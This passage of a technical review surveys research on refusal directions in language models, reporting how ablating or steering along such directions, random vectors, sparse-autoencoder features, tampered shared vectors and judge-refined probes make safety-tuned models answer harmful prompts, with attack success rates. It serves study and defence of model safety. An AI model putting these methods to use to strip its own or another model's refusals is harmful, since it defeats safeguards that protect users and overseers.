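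Perpendicular directions can still act on the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the difference in means also became weaker in later layers. Ablating the difference in means likewise weakened the perpendicular direction. They therefore searched for "representationally independent" directions, where ablating either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer examined.

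Several independent directions controlled refusal better than random ones, although each additional direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference in means alone. Combining differences in means from several layers did not improve results in this way, which suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of refusal.

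The training method may have made the directions more alike. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised each direction to reproduce example answers and refusals, which they had generated by steering with the original difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* took its 11 categories from four datasets. Six concern safety, policy or professional advice. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, and two cover incomplete or unanswerable questions. The last covers benign prompts that models wrongly refuse.

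For each category, the study computed a difference in means between 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Most categories shared a pool of benign prompts, so the directions differed mainly because of the prompts that called for refusal. As with the harmful sets in the previous section, these differences may partly reflect topic.

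Adding the directions had much the same effect whichever category they came from. The test set had 100 prompts that called for a refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93% of the benign ones. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. Some directions made the model say it was not human, while others made it raise moral objections or briefly express confusion.

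These rates are weak evidence that the directions share a mechanism, because the rates can't differ much when a model refuses almost everything. One exception was Qwen-7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left refusal rates at about 50% in both groups.

Ablation gave much more varied results. The study measured how many previously refused prompts the model no longer refused after each direction was gone:

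| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Benign prompts wrongly refused | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A likely reason the mixture works well is that averaging over many categories cancels what is specific to each and keeps what they share. Consistent with this, the study used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, and found a core of refusal features common to many categories, along with others specific to a few.

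The low figures for general safety are hard to reconcile with the paper's ablation results. The paper reports that ablating the safety direction made refusals of safety prompts collapse but left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. Differences between the test sets may explain part of this discrepancy, but probably not a figure as low as 1.8%.

### Refusal on instruction

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions an investigator must edit together to control refusal. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if control improves as the number of directions rises to t and then levels off. Adding the directions must cause the behaviour, ablating them must stop it, and the text must be coherent in both cases.

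They compared safety refusals with what they call refusal in general contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline every request, including a question about nuclear fission. For safety refusals, they contrasted 200 harmful prompts with 200 harmless ones. For general refusals, they paired each of 200 harmless questions with a refusal and a helpful answer, then compared the activations at the end of the two texts. They used three standard methods to extract one, two, three or five directions from each set of differences.

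In both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough to control safety refusals, and adding more brought little improvement. Different extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well. Even five directions failed to control general refusals. Ablating them had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it altered refusals but made the text less coherent. The safety directions also did little to stop general refusals.

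Wang and colleagues show that their five directions were insufficient to control general refusal, but a different set of five might still work. In one test, Llama also kept refusing plain harmful prompts, even though a single direction from the harmful–harmless contrast had stopped those refusals. The five directions must therefore have missed one that was known to work. An activation at the end of a finished refusal may mostly reflect that the text was a refusal, whereas an attack has to change the decision before the text begins.

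Studies of refusal's shape seem to conflict largely because they measure different things. Arditi et al. and Wang et al. found that removing one direction is usually enough to stop safety refusals. The dimension of a cone describes how varied those single directions can be, so a five-dimensional cone does not mean that an attacker must remove five directions. The category study varied the reason for refusing. Together, these results contradict the idea of a unique refusal direction, but not the claim that one well-chosen direction can be enough.

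### The steering Hessian

Two directions may both affect refusal, but one may do so consistently across prompts while the other does so erratically. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain this difference through the curvature of the model's response.

They measured behaviour with a loss, a number that is low when the steered model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen target token. For refusal the token was "I", as in "I can't help with that". For a steering vector v,

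L(v) = average over prompts of −log p(target token | prompt, v)

The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the numbers in the steering vector:

H_ij = ∂²L / ∂v_i ∂v_j

If g is the gradient, or slope, of the loss, then a small step of size ε along a direction u of length 1 changes the loss as follows:

L(v + εu) ≈ L(v) + ε(g·u) + ½ε²(uᵀHu)

The last term measures curvature. When u is an eigenvector of H, a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, uᵀHu equals the eigenvalue, or stretch factor. Sharp directions are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value, and flat directions are those with the smallest. A step of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss through curvature when the eigenvalue is 100, but only 0.0005 when it is 0.1.

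Curvature measures how much the slope changes along a direction, so a direction with low curvature has a nearly constant slope. If that slope is steep, moving along the direction can still change behaviour a great deal.

The main term in the Hessian is usually proportional to the average of JᵀSJ over prompts, where J measures how much each token's score changes with each number in the activation, and S depends on the model's next-token probabilities. A sharp direction is therefore mostly one in which a small push changes the next-token scores a lot. According to Azizi and colleagues, the push raises the scores of different tokens on different prompts, so its effect on the intended behaviour is erratic.

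One study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal, at three layers each, giving 36 conditions. Each condition used a steering vector built from 20 contrasting pairs. The part of the vector lying along the 15 sharpest directions made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length. Steering with this part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of prompts. For refusal, this reversal rate was 100% at all three layers in Llama, at least 97% in Qwen, and 61% to 72% in Mistral.

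A share of 1% to 5% of the squared norm corresponds to 10% to 22% of the length, since √0.01 = 0.1 and √0.05 ≈ 0.22. Azizi and colleagues rescaled the sharp part to the original vector's full length before testing it, making it roughly 4.5 to 10 times as large as in that vector. Random directions also had reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions, so the lower rates for sharp directions are unremarkable. The measure may inflate both sets of rates, because the paper counts a prompt as reversed whenever the steered model prefers the wrong token, even if the model already did so without steering.

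Removing the sharp part from the original vector is a more practical test, and it produced better text than the full vector in all 25 conditions tested. In Qwen, for example, a vector meant to strengthen refusal lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, while the same vector without its sharp part raised it to 88–98%.

The same idea applies to attacks. Azizi and colleagues reversed the vectors to weaken refusal and counted the harmful requests that the model answered at least partly:

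| Steering vector, reversed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6% | 8% |
| Full vector | 68% | 33% |
| Sharp part only | 42% | 0% |
| Full vector without its sharp part | 80% | 40% |

Removing the sharp part improved the attack by about six of 50 requests for Qwen and seven of 100 for Llama, so the improvement is only suggestive. The sharp part on its own was clearly a poor attack. Nearly all of Qwen's 42% were incoherent partial answers, and Llama refused everything. Steering the other way with the sharp part also made both models refuse 95% to 97% of safe prompts. If the sharp part were a refusal control with its sign reversed, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects, so the results fit better with it disrupting the model.

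The sharp directions were also unrelated to the directions in which activations vary most. This is consistent with the LDA result, because we cannot tell from the spread of the activations which changes the later layers will amplify. But finding the sharp directions requires gradients, so the attacker that Chen and colleagues assume could not use this method.

### Predicting steerability before generating text

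Some researchers have looked for signs that a steering vector will be unreliable in the activations used to build it. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-2-7B on 36 datasets of two-choice questions. Steering shifted about a third of test samples away from the intended answer, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

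Steering tended to have a larger effect and go wrong less often when the activation difference for each pair of training examples pointed roughly the same way as the average difference. It also tended to work better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the line joining their averages. Braun and colleagues also found that changing the prompt format could produce vectors that performed similarly even though their cosine similarity was as low as 0.07.

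Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six models and 38 datasets, including seven on safety. They defined steerability as the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer grew with steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

where μ is the difference in means and the denominator adds up the variances of all the numbers in the activations within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which means it accounted for about 58% of the variation. Agreement among individual differences did nearly as well.

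To see why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations that contained a known direction and many distracting features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means recovered the known direction. A high ratio may therefore predict good steering because it indicates a well-estimated direction. However, the evidence from real models is only correlational.

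This does not contradict Dang and Ngo's result for LDA, because they compared methods of finding a direction, while Braun et al. and Bhattarai and Alhanai compared datasets using one method, the difference in means. Good separation between the groups in a dataset suggests that the difference in means is reliable for that dataset, but the direction that separates the groups best can still be a feature that the model barely uses.

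In attacks on refusal, a high signal-to-noise ratio also cannot show that the benign prompts were well chosen. Both studies used pairs that differed only in the answer, so the topic largely cancelled out, but it rarely does between harmful and benign prompts. In the previous section's computer security example, everyday benign prompts give a ratio of 25/3 ≈ 8.3, while benign security prompts give 9/3 = 3, even though the direction from the everyday prompts contains more topic than refusal.

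As a more direct check, Dang and Ngo used stored activations to calculate whether an edit would change the model's next token. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the difference in means would have changed the first token of the answer for only 8% of harmful prompts, and the attack success rate was 10%. For a given direction, this check needs only harmful prompts. But it can overestimate attack success. In Gemma-2-9B, the edit would have changed the first token for 98% of harmful prompts, while attack success reached only about 15%.

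## Can random or harmless directions weaken safety training?

Steering a safety-tuned model along a direction chosen without reference to refusal can make it answer some harmful prompts. Random directions usually succeed on a few percent of attempts, and vectors meant for harmless purposes sometimes weaken safety training much more. Drawing a random direction requires no prompts, so its success rate is a baseline for judging how much an attack gains from comparing harmful and benign prompts.

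### Random directions

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) drew 1,000 random directions for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tried every direction on the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten categories of harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of the prompts.

With steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. The paper summarises its results as a rise from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt, but some of its figures fall outside that range. Llama complied in 13% of cases involving fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content. In a preliminary test on a single prompt, the strongest steering produced 18% compliance.

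On average, a random direction worked on 4.6 of the 100 prompts. On Llama, 387 of the 1,000 directions worked on at least five.

A judge model counted an answer as compliance only if it carried out the harmful request or gave substantial help with it. Disclaimers made no difference, and incoherent or repetitive text always counted as safe. Refusal may therefore have failed more often than the compliance rates show, since gibberish in place of a refusal was not counted as compliance. In Falcon3-7B, the third model, compliance rose with steering strength and then fell as the text became incoherent.

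People checked the judge by reviewing one answer it had labelled harmful for each of the 100 prompts, and they agreed with 94 of the labels. Few of the counted successes are therefore likely to be false alarms, although this check could not reveal harmful answers that the judge had missed. Since every prompt had an answer labelled harmful, the check also implies that random steering produced at least one apparent success on each prompt.

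Steering in a random direction might simply damage the model, so Korznikov and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. At the strength used in the main experiment, Llama's accuracy fell by less than 1%, which shows that it kept most of its knowledge. But an MMLU answer is a single letter, so a good score is weak evidence that longer answers stay coherent and on topic.

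Success rates were far higher in other experiments with random noise. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, broke Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on 89 of 100 harmful prompts and Llama-3.1-8B's on 96. However, they counted a prompt as broken if noise at any one layer succeeded, so each prompt got 28 tries on Qwen2.5-7B, one per layer. If each try had an independent 3.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.962²⁸ ≈ 0.66).

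The rates at the most vulnerable layer were 45% for Qwen and 41% for Llama, still about ten times the averages in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Gu and colleagues steered more strongly, used different prompts and a different judge, and picked the most vulnerable layer after seeing the results. Any of these could raise the rate, so a success rate for random steering is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions.

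### Features with harmless labels

People who steer models rarely use random directions. They often use features from sparse autoencoders. The version that Korznikov and colleagues describe breaks an activation into features in two steps:

z = TopK(W_eᵀ x)

x̂ = W_d z

The first step turns the activation x into a long list of numbers, z, and TopK sets all but the largest few to zero. Each place in the list is a feature. The second step multiplies each active feature's number by that feature's direction, a column of W_d, and adds the results to get the rebuilt activation, x̂. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to respond to something recognisable, such as Python code.

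Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes using a language model such as GPT-4 to do this. Researchers then steer a model with the feature by adding the feature's direction to that model's activations.

A feature's label describes what activates it, not what the model does when someone adds the feature's direction. Steering also adds the direction at every ordinary token, including many where the feature would normally be inactive, so a harmless label is weak evidence that steering with the feature is safe.

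Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 features on Llama-3.1-8B and found an average compliance rate of 4.6%, the same as for random directions. With 817 of the features, the model complied with at least one harmful prompt. The number of features that worked on at least five prompts is 353 in the paper's text but 668 in a figure caption. The most damaging feature, which worked on 35 prompts, was labeled as relating to modal verbs that express possibility. Another damaging feature was for brand identity.

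The equal averages may understate the damage from features. The random directions acted at a middle layer and the features at a later one, where random steering is less effective. When both acted at the same layer and strength, the compliance rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with features than with random directions, but that comparison used only one prompt.

If the damage comes mostly from how far the activation moves, moving it along a feature's direction would do about as much harm as moving it equally far in any other direction. Feature directions may do slightly more harm because later layers respond more strongly to directions that the model normally uses. The paper doesn't test either idea directly.

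Screening out the dangerous features would be difficult. A feature that made the model comply with a harmful prompt in one category was usually not much more likely than average to do so in another, so a feature could appear safe when tested on a few harmful prompts and still make the model comply with others.

### Vectors learned from harmless data

A developer may steer a deployed model for ordinary reasons, such as reducing over-refusal, while outsiders can only send it text. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this setup on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B with two steering vectors.

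Neither the compliance vector nor the JSON vector required harmful prompts. The compliance vector came from 100 benign instructions, each paired with a short refusal and a short agreement to help, and is the main direction that separated the two kinds of response. The JSON vector is the difference in means between prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format.

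The steered models then received 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, with no added jailbreak. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's from 0% to 11.5%.

The compliance result shows that benign prompts can be enough to find a direction that weakens refusal of harmful ones. This is less surprising than the phrase "benign data" makes it sound. Although the instructions were harmless, the vector came from the contrast between refusing and agreeing, so it had much the same purpose as a reversed refusal direction.

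The JSON vector is a better test of whether an unrelated goal can weaken safety, but the evidence is mixed. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful prompts, the JSON vector lowered refusal rates by 2 to 15 percentage points according to one judge and by 3 to 5 according to another. The two judges also put the refusal rate of unsteered Llama-3-8B at 25% and 86%, a much larger gap than the JSON vector's effect.

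Steering also made the models easier to attack with text alone. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded 77% of the time against unsteered Llama-2-7B, 95% with the compliance vector, and about 89% with the JSON vector. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning weaken safety too.

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering weakens safety mainly at the start of an answer. Refusals usually open with words such as "Sorry", whereas a compliant answer may open with "Sure" and a JSON answer with a bracket. Every later token depends on the opening the model has written. Consistent with this, steering changed the next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens.

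They also suggest that steering makes the activations of harmful prompts resemble those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of Llama-3-8B's activations, 60.8% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. But on SORRY-Bench, the compliance vector cut the model's refusal rate by 14 or 56 points, depending on the judge, and the JSON vector cut it by only 2 or 3. Crossing to the harmless side of the map is therefore a poor guide to what the model will do.

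Xiong and colleagues also tried a remedy, on Llama-3-8B only. They built a new vector from 50 benign prompts with agreements to help and 50 harmful prompts with refusals:

| Llama-3-8B | Harmful prompts sent directly | Harmful prompts rewritten by the automated attack | Benign prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 4% | 73% | 2% |
| Compliance vector | 36% | 93% | 0% |
| Vector from mixed data | 5% | 76% | 1% |

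The first two columns give attack success rates. The mixed data cut direct attack success from 36% to 5%, but all three figures for the new vector are close to those for the unsteered model. The new vector may be safe mainly because it has little effect. The unsteered model refused only two of 100 benign prompts, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

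*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* offers a geometric explanation for the damage. The audit covered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy and survival instinct. It tested the models on harmful prompts, both alone and combined with one of two simple text attacks: an instruction to begin with an agreeable sentence, or an instruction not to use apologies and other typical refusal language.

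Depending on the vector, attack success rose by as much as 57 points or fell by as much as 50. Steering on its own usually changed attack success by less than 15 points, and the largest changes came from combining steering with a text attack. The name of a trait did not reliably predict whether its vector would raise or lower attack success. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AIs lowered it.

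A better guide was the cosine between each vector and the model's refusal direction. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction tended to raise attack success, and vectors that pointed along it tended to lower it. To test whether this overlap was the cause, the audit ablated the refusal direction from each vector and steered again. These are the results with the first text attack:

| Model | Correlation between overlap and effect on attack success | Average change in attack success, original vectors | Average change, overlap removed |
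| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.15 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.93 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | −0.93 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.92 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.95 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.94 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The averages don't show whether attack success went up or down. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but the pattern is consistent. Even the exception, Qwen2.5-3B, had correlations of −0.82 and −0.94 in the other two conditions.

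Removing the overlap typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%, a much smaller effect than these correlations might suggest. If the overlap were the whole cause, removing it would have eliminated the change. The audit suggests that the vectors also overlap with other directions that control refusal, or that later layers turn what is left of the vector into a change in refusal.

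### Can both findings hold?

Korznikov and colleagues checked the same kind of overlap for the 30 most damaging features and found almost none. Their cosine with the refusal direction averaged 0.027, and the most damaging feature's was 0.005. Two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so the features were about as unrelated to the refusal direction as random vectors would be.

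This does not contradict the audit, which explains why some trait vectors change safety more than others. Many of those vectors clearly overlapped with the refusal direction. For plain harmful prompts, the audit's fitted lines imply that a cosine of 0.027 would *lower* attack success, and by only about 0.5 to 1.4 points per unit of steering strength. The two papers measure strength differently, so the comparison is rough, but overlap this small cannot plausibly explain a feature that works on 35 of 100 prompts.

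The compliance rates before steering also differed. Korznikov and colleagues began with models that complied with none of the prompts, so they could not detect whether a direction strengthened refusal. The audit's text attacks often succeeded without steering, so steering could lower their success rate as well as raise it.

A direction can weaken refusal without overlapping with it if a later layer uses that direction to compute refusal. Suppose a toy model has one number for signs of harm and another for attention to format. A later layer subtracts the second from the first, and the model refuses if the result is at least 2.

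| Prompt | Harm | Format | Result | Format after steering | Result after steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 1 | 3: refuses | 4 | 0: answers |
| B | 8 | 1 | 7: refuses | 4 | 4: refuses |

Steering adds 3 to the format number. This change has no component along the refusal direction at the layer where it is made, since the model computes that direction later. It still makes the model answer prompt A, but the model continues to refuse prompt B because its signs of harm are stronger. A real model would have many such interactions, which could explain why a feature that works on one prompt often fails on another.

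Random directions may also share weak effects. Korznikov and colleagues averaged several random vectors that had each made the model comply with the same prompt, then tested the average on the other 99 prompts. On average across models, compliance was about four times as high as with ordinary random steering, although it was lower on Qwen2.5-32B.

Geometry could explain an improvement of this kind. Suppose 16 nearly perpendicular vectors each have a cosine of 0.02 with some direction that weakens refusal. Averaging them cancels much of what they don't share, so the average's cosine with that direction is √16 = 4 times as large, or 0.08. If this happened, tiny overlaps do matter, but the direction need not be the standard refusal direction.

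Attackers can also tamper with shared vectors. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) altered a few words in the example texts used to build harmless-looking vectors. This raised attack success by 19 to 51 points, mostly without weakening the advertised effect. Removing the refusal direction undid about 82% of the increase, far more than in the audit, as expected, because the tampering was designed to create overlap with that direction. With the original vectors, for goals such as writing in Spanish or in lowercase, attack success stayed below 11% in seven of eight cases.

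A vector can weaken safety by overlapping with the refusal direction, and this is probably the main way it does so when someone has created the overlap deliberately. But a vector with low overlap can still be unsafe.

### Separating the safety cost from the intended effect

If the standard refusal direction accounts for only part of the damage, another direction might account for more of it. In August 2026, Li and Kasneci's *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* presented a method that searches for one. The method learns a direction u, removes a steering vector v's component along u, and rescales the result, v*, to v's original length. It looks for the u whose removal best preserves refusal of harmful prompts, subject to two limits. On prompts that bring out the intended trait, v* must change the model's outputs in nearly the same way as v. On benign prompts, v* must not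 make refusal more likely than it is without steering.

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits: power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility, which is willingness to accept correction. They measured attack success on plain harmful prompts and under six text attacks, three of which the search had not used. The table gives the averages:

| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
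| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid about 13% of the increase on Qwen2.5-7B, 45% on Qwen2.5-14B and 15% on Llama. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the increase on Llama and more than all of it on the Qwen models. On average, the corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models.

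The method also worked on a vector for concise answers, which has no obvious connection with safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised average attack success by 8 points. With the corrected vector, attack success was 12 points below the unsteered level, and the answers were just as short.

Li and Kasneci conclude that a vector's harm to safety can be separated from its intended effect. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that there is often a similar vector that has the same intended effect and harms safety less. For some attacks, the success rate falls below the unsteered level. If the method only removed a harmful part and left a neutral remainder, the rate should return to that level. The remainder must itself make those attacks harder, and the search favors vectors that do this.

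The corrected vectors probably do not act as a simple refusal direction. Reversing a refusal direction should weaken refusal, but on Qwen2.5-7B these vectors lowered the success of a role-play attack by 11 points when added and by 29 when reversed.

The directions learned for different traits partly overlapped, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. To test whether one correction could work for a new vector, Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions they had learned for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. This reduced the increase in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level, so the best result seems to require learning a separate direction for each vector.

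That search needed benign prompts. When Li and Kasneci dropped the limit on refusing them, false refusals for the corrigibility vector on Llama rose 13 points above the unsteered level, while attack success was only about a point lower than with the full method. When they dropped both limits, false refusals rose by 50 points, because the easiest way to preserve refusal of harmful prompts was to refuse almost everything.

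## Which steered samples are informative, and must benign prompts be among them?

Chen and colleagues refine their first steering direction by steering the model with it, having a judge label the answers as faithful or unfaithful, and retraining their linear probe with the labelled activations added. They use only harmful prompts for this step, mainly because a good answer is much easier to spoil than to produce, so a spoiled answer gives little information about the direction.

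### Judged samples compared with more prompts

Chen and colleagues tested whether the judged samples help only because they add data. They trained the probe on 1,742 unsteered activations, from 871 harmful and 871 benign prompts, compared with at most 1,100 activations when they used judged samples. The average harmfulness score, over 12 hardened models and three judges, was 44% with the initial direction, 46% with the larger set of prompts and 70% with judged samples. Extra prompts added at most 6 points to the average score of any attack they tried.

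Extra prompts raised the score only slightly on average, but its changes on individual models were sometimes large. The score rose from 18% to 58% on one hardened version of Llama-3 and fell from 47% to 30% on one hardened version of Mistral.

Chen and colleagues blame the confound described earlier, since a larger set reduces random error in the direction but does not remove the differences in topic and ethics. With steered samples, both the faithful and unfaithful answers can come from harmful prompts, so those differences largely cancel.

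This comparison does not show that benign prompts make poor steered samples, because the larger set contained no steered activations and nobody judged the answers. Chen and colleagues also used held-out harmful prompts to pick the best of the refined attack's successive directions, which may account for some of its gain.

### Model extraction and active learning

The idea of learning from judged samples comes from research on model extraction, in which someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs builds a close copy of it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*.

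Extraction is easy when the model reports its confidence. Logistic regression, for example, computes a probability p from an input x with weights w and an offset b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

Each query gives one linear equation. A model with d weights and one offset has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy a digit classifier they had trained on Amazon's service, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

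If the model returns only a label, each query shows which side of the decision boundary the input is on, but not how far away it is. For this case, Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy on some labelled inputs, queried the model on the inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrained the copy. For linear models, the copy needed 827 queries on average to reach more than 99% agreement with the original. That is about 20 times as many as solving the equations would take, but the method worked clearly better than choosing inputs at random.

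Chen and colleagues treat the search for a steering direction as the same problem. They suppose there is an ideal probe that separates faithful from unfaithful activations. A steered activation serves as the query and the judge's label as the reply. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because Amazon's classifier existed and returned consistent replies, while the ideal probe is hypothetical and the judge's labels are sometimes wrong.

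Choosing which examples to label is called active learning. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, illustrate its advantage with a line from 0 to 1 and a boundary that separates points with one label from points with the other. Querying the middle of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten labels locate the boundary to within about 0.001. With randomly chosen points, the gap around the boundary after n labels is about 2/n on average, so the same precision takes about 2,000 labels.

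The random learner wastes most of its labels on points whose label it could already have predicted. Cohn and colleagues define the region of uncertainty as the set of points that two rules label differently even though both fit all the labels so far. A label from outside this region cannot rule out any of the remaining rules. In steering, the points inside the region correspond to activations near the current probe's boundary, where the probe gives little indication of whether the answer will be faithful.

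### When samples near the boundary are less useful

Chen and colleagues had at most 1,100 examples, while an activation has thousands of numbers. For a Llama model with 4,096 numbers per activation, that is about one example for every four weights. Tramèr and colleagues tested budgets from half to 100 times the number of unknowns, so their results do not cover a ratio this low.

*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang, 2022) proves for logistic regression that, under certain assumptions, sampling near the boundary gives a worse classifier than random sampling when labels are scarce. This holds even if the labels are perfect and the learner uses the true boundary to choose the samples. The paper reports the same effect on real datasets from fields such as finance and medicine.

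A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one feature determines the label and 1,000 others are random noise, each with variance 1. The learner reverses the sign of the negative examples, then averages all 100 examples to estimate the direction. The noise in this average has length about √(1,000/100) ≈ 3.2. If the examples lie 3 units from the boundary on average, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.69 with the true direction. At 0.3 units, the cosine is about 0.09, because the average value of the relevant feature is much smaller than the noise.

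One result from Chen and colleagues fits this pattern. They sample near the probe's boundary by default, but when they instead sampled activations that the probe confidently classified as faithful, the average harmfulness score rose by 2 points. They call the result preliminary, and a gain this small could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that boundary samples are best for steering. The large gain from judged samples may come mostly from the judge's labels on steered answers rather than from where the samples lie.

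### Why spoiled benign answers may reveal little

Chen and colleagues argue that a prompt has few faithful answers and a vast number of unfaithful ones. If a steered model answers a harmful prompt faithfully, the push must therefore have had roughly the right direction and strength, whereas almost any sufficiently strong push could make it answer a benign prompt unfaithfully. They point to circuit breaking as a defence that deliberately causes such unfaithful answers on harmful prompts.

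This toy model has two numbers per activation, with the first measuring refusal and the second measuring something unrelated. The model answers faithfully only if both numbers are between −3 and 3. A harmful prompt starts at (5, 0), where the model refuses, and a benign prompt starts at (1, 0). The table shows the share of all possible directions in which a push changes each answer:

| Length of the push | Harmful prompt's answer becomes faithful | Benign prompt's answer becomes unfaithful |
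| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 5.5 | 18% | 100% |

With the longer push, the toy model behaves as Chen and colleagues describe. A push in any direction spoils the benign answer, but only a push within about 33 degrees of the correct direction produces a faithful answer to the harmful prompt. The asymmetry disappears with the shorter push, which spoils the benign answer only if it points roughly towards refusal. The argument therefore depends on the strength of the push as well as on the number of possible bad answers.

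Spoiled benign samples can also distort the next version of the direction. Suppose the investigator has one unfaithful example at (5, 0) and one faithful example at (1, 0). Their difference is (4, 0), which is pure refusal. Then a push in an irrelevant direction moves the benign prompt to (1, 4), where the model writes gibberish. If the judge labels this answer unfaithful, the average unfaithful activation becomes (3, 2) and the difference becomes (2, 2), so half the new direction is irrelevant to refusal. The samples in one round all come from the same steering direction, so these errors don't cancel out as they would if the pushes went in opposite directions.

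### How much one answer changes the odds

A likelihood ratio makes it possible to put numbers on the argument. It compares how often a result occurs with a sound direction and how often it occurs with a random one:

likelihood ratio = P(result | sound direction) / P(result | random direction)

Multiplying the odds that a direction is sound by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. Suppose a sound direction makes the model answer a harmful prompt 70% of the time and a random one 5% of the time, while a sound direction spoils a benign answer 90% of the time and a random one 80% of the time. These rates are illustrative, although the 5% is close to the average success rate of random directions in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments.

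| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the direction is sound, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompt, faithful answer | 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 | 93% |
| Harmful prompt, unfaithful answer | 0.30 / 0.95 ≈ 0.32 | 24% |
| Benign prompt, unfaithful answer | 0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 1.1 | 53% |
| Benign prompt, faithful answer | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 | 33% |

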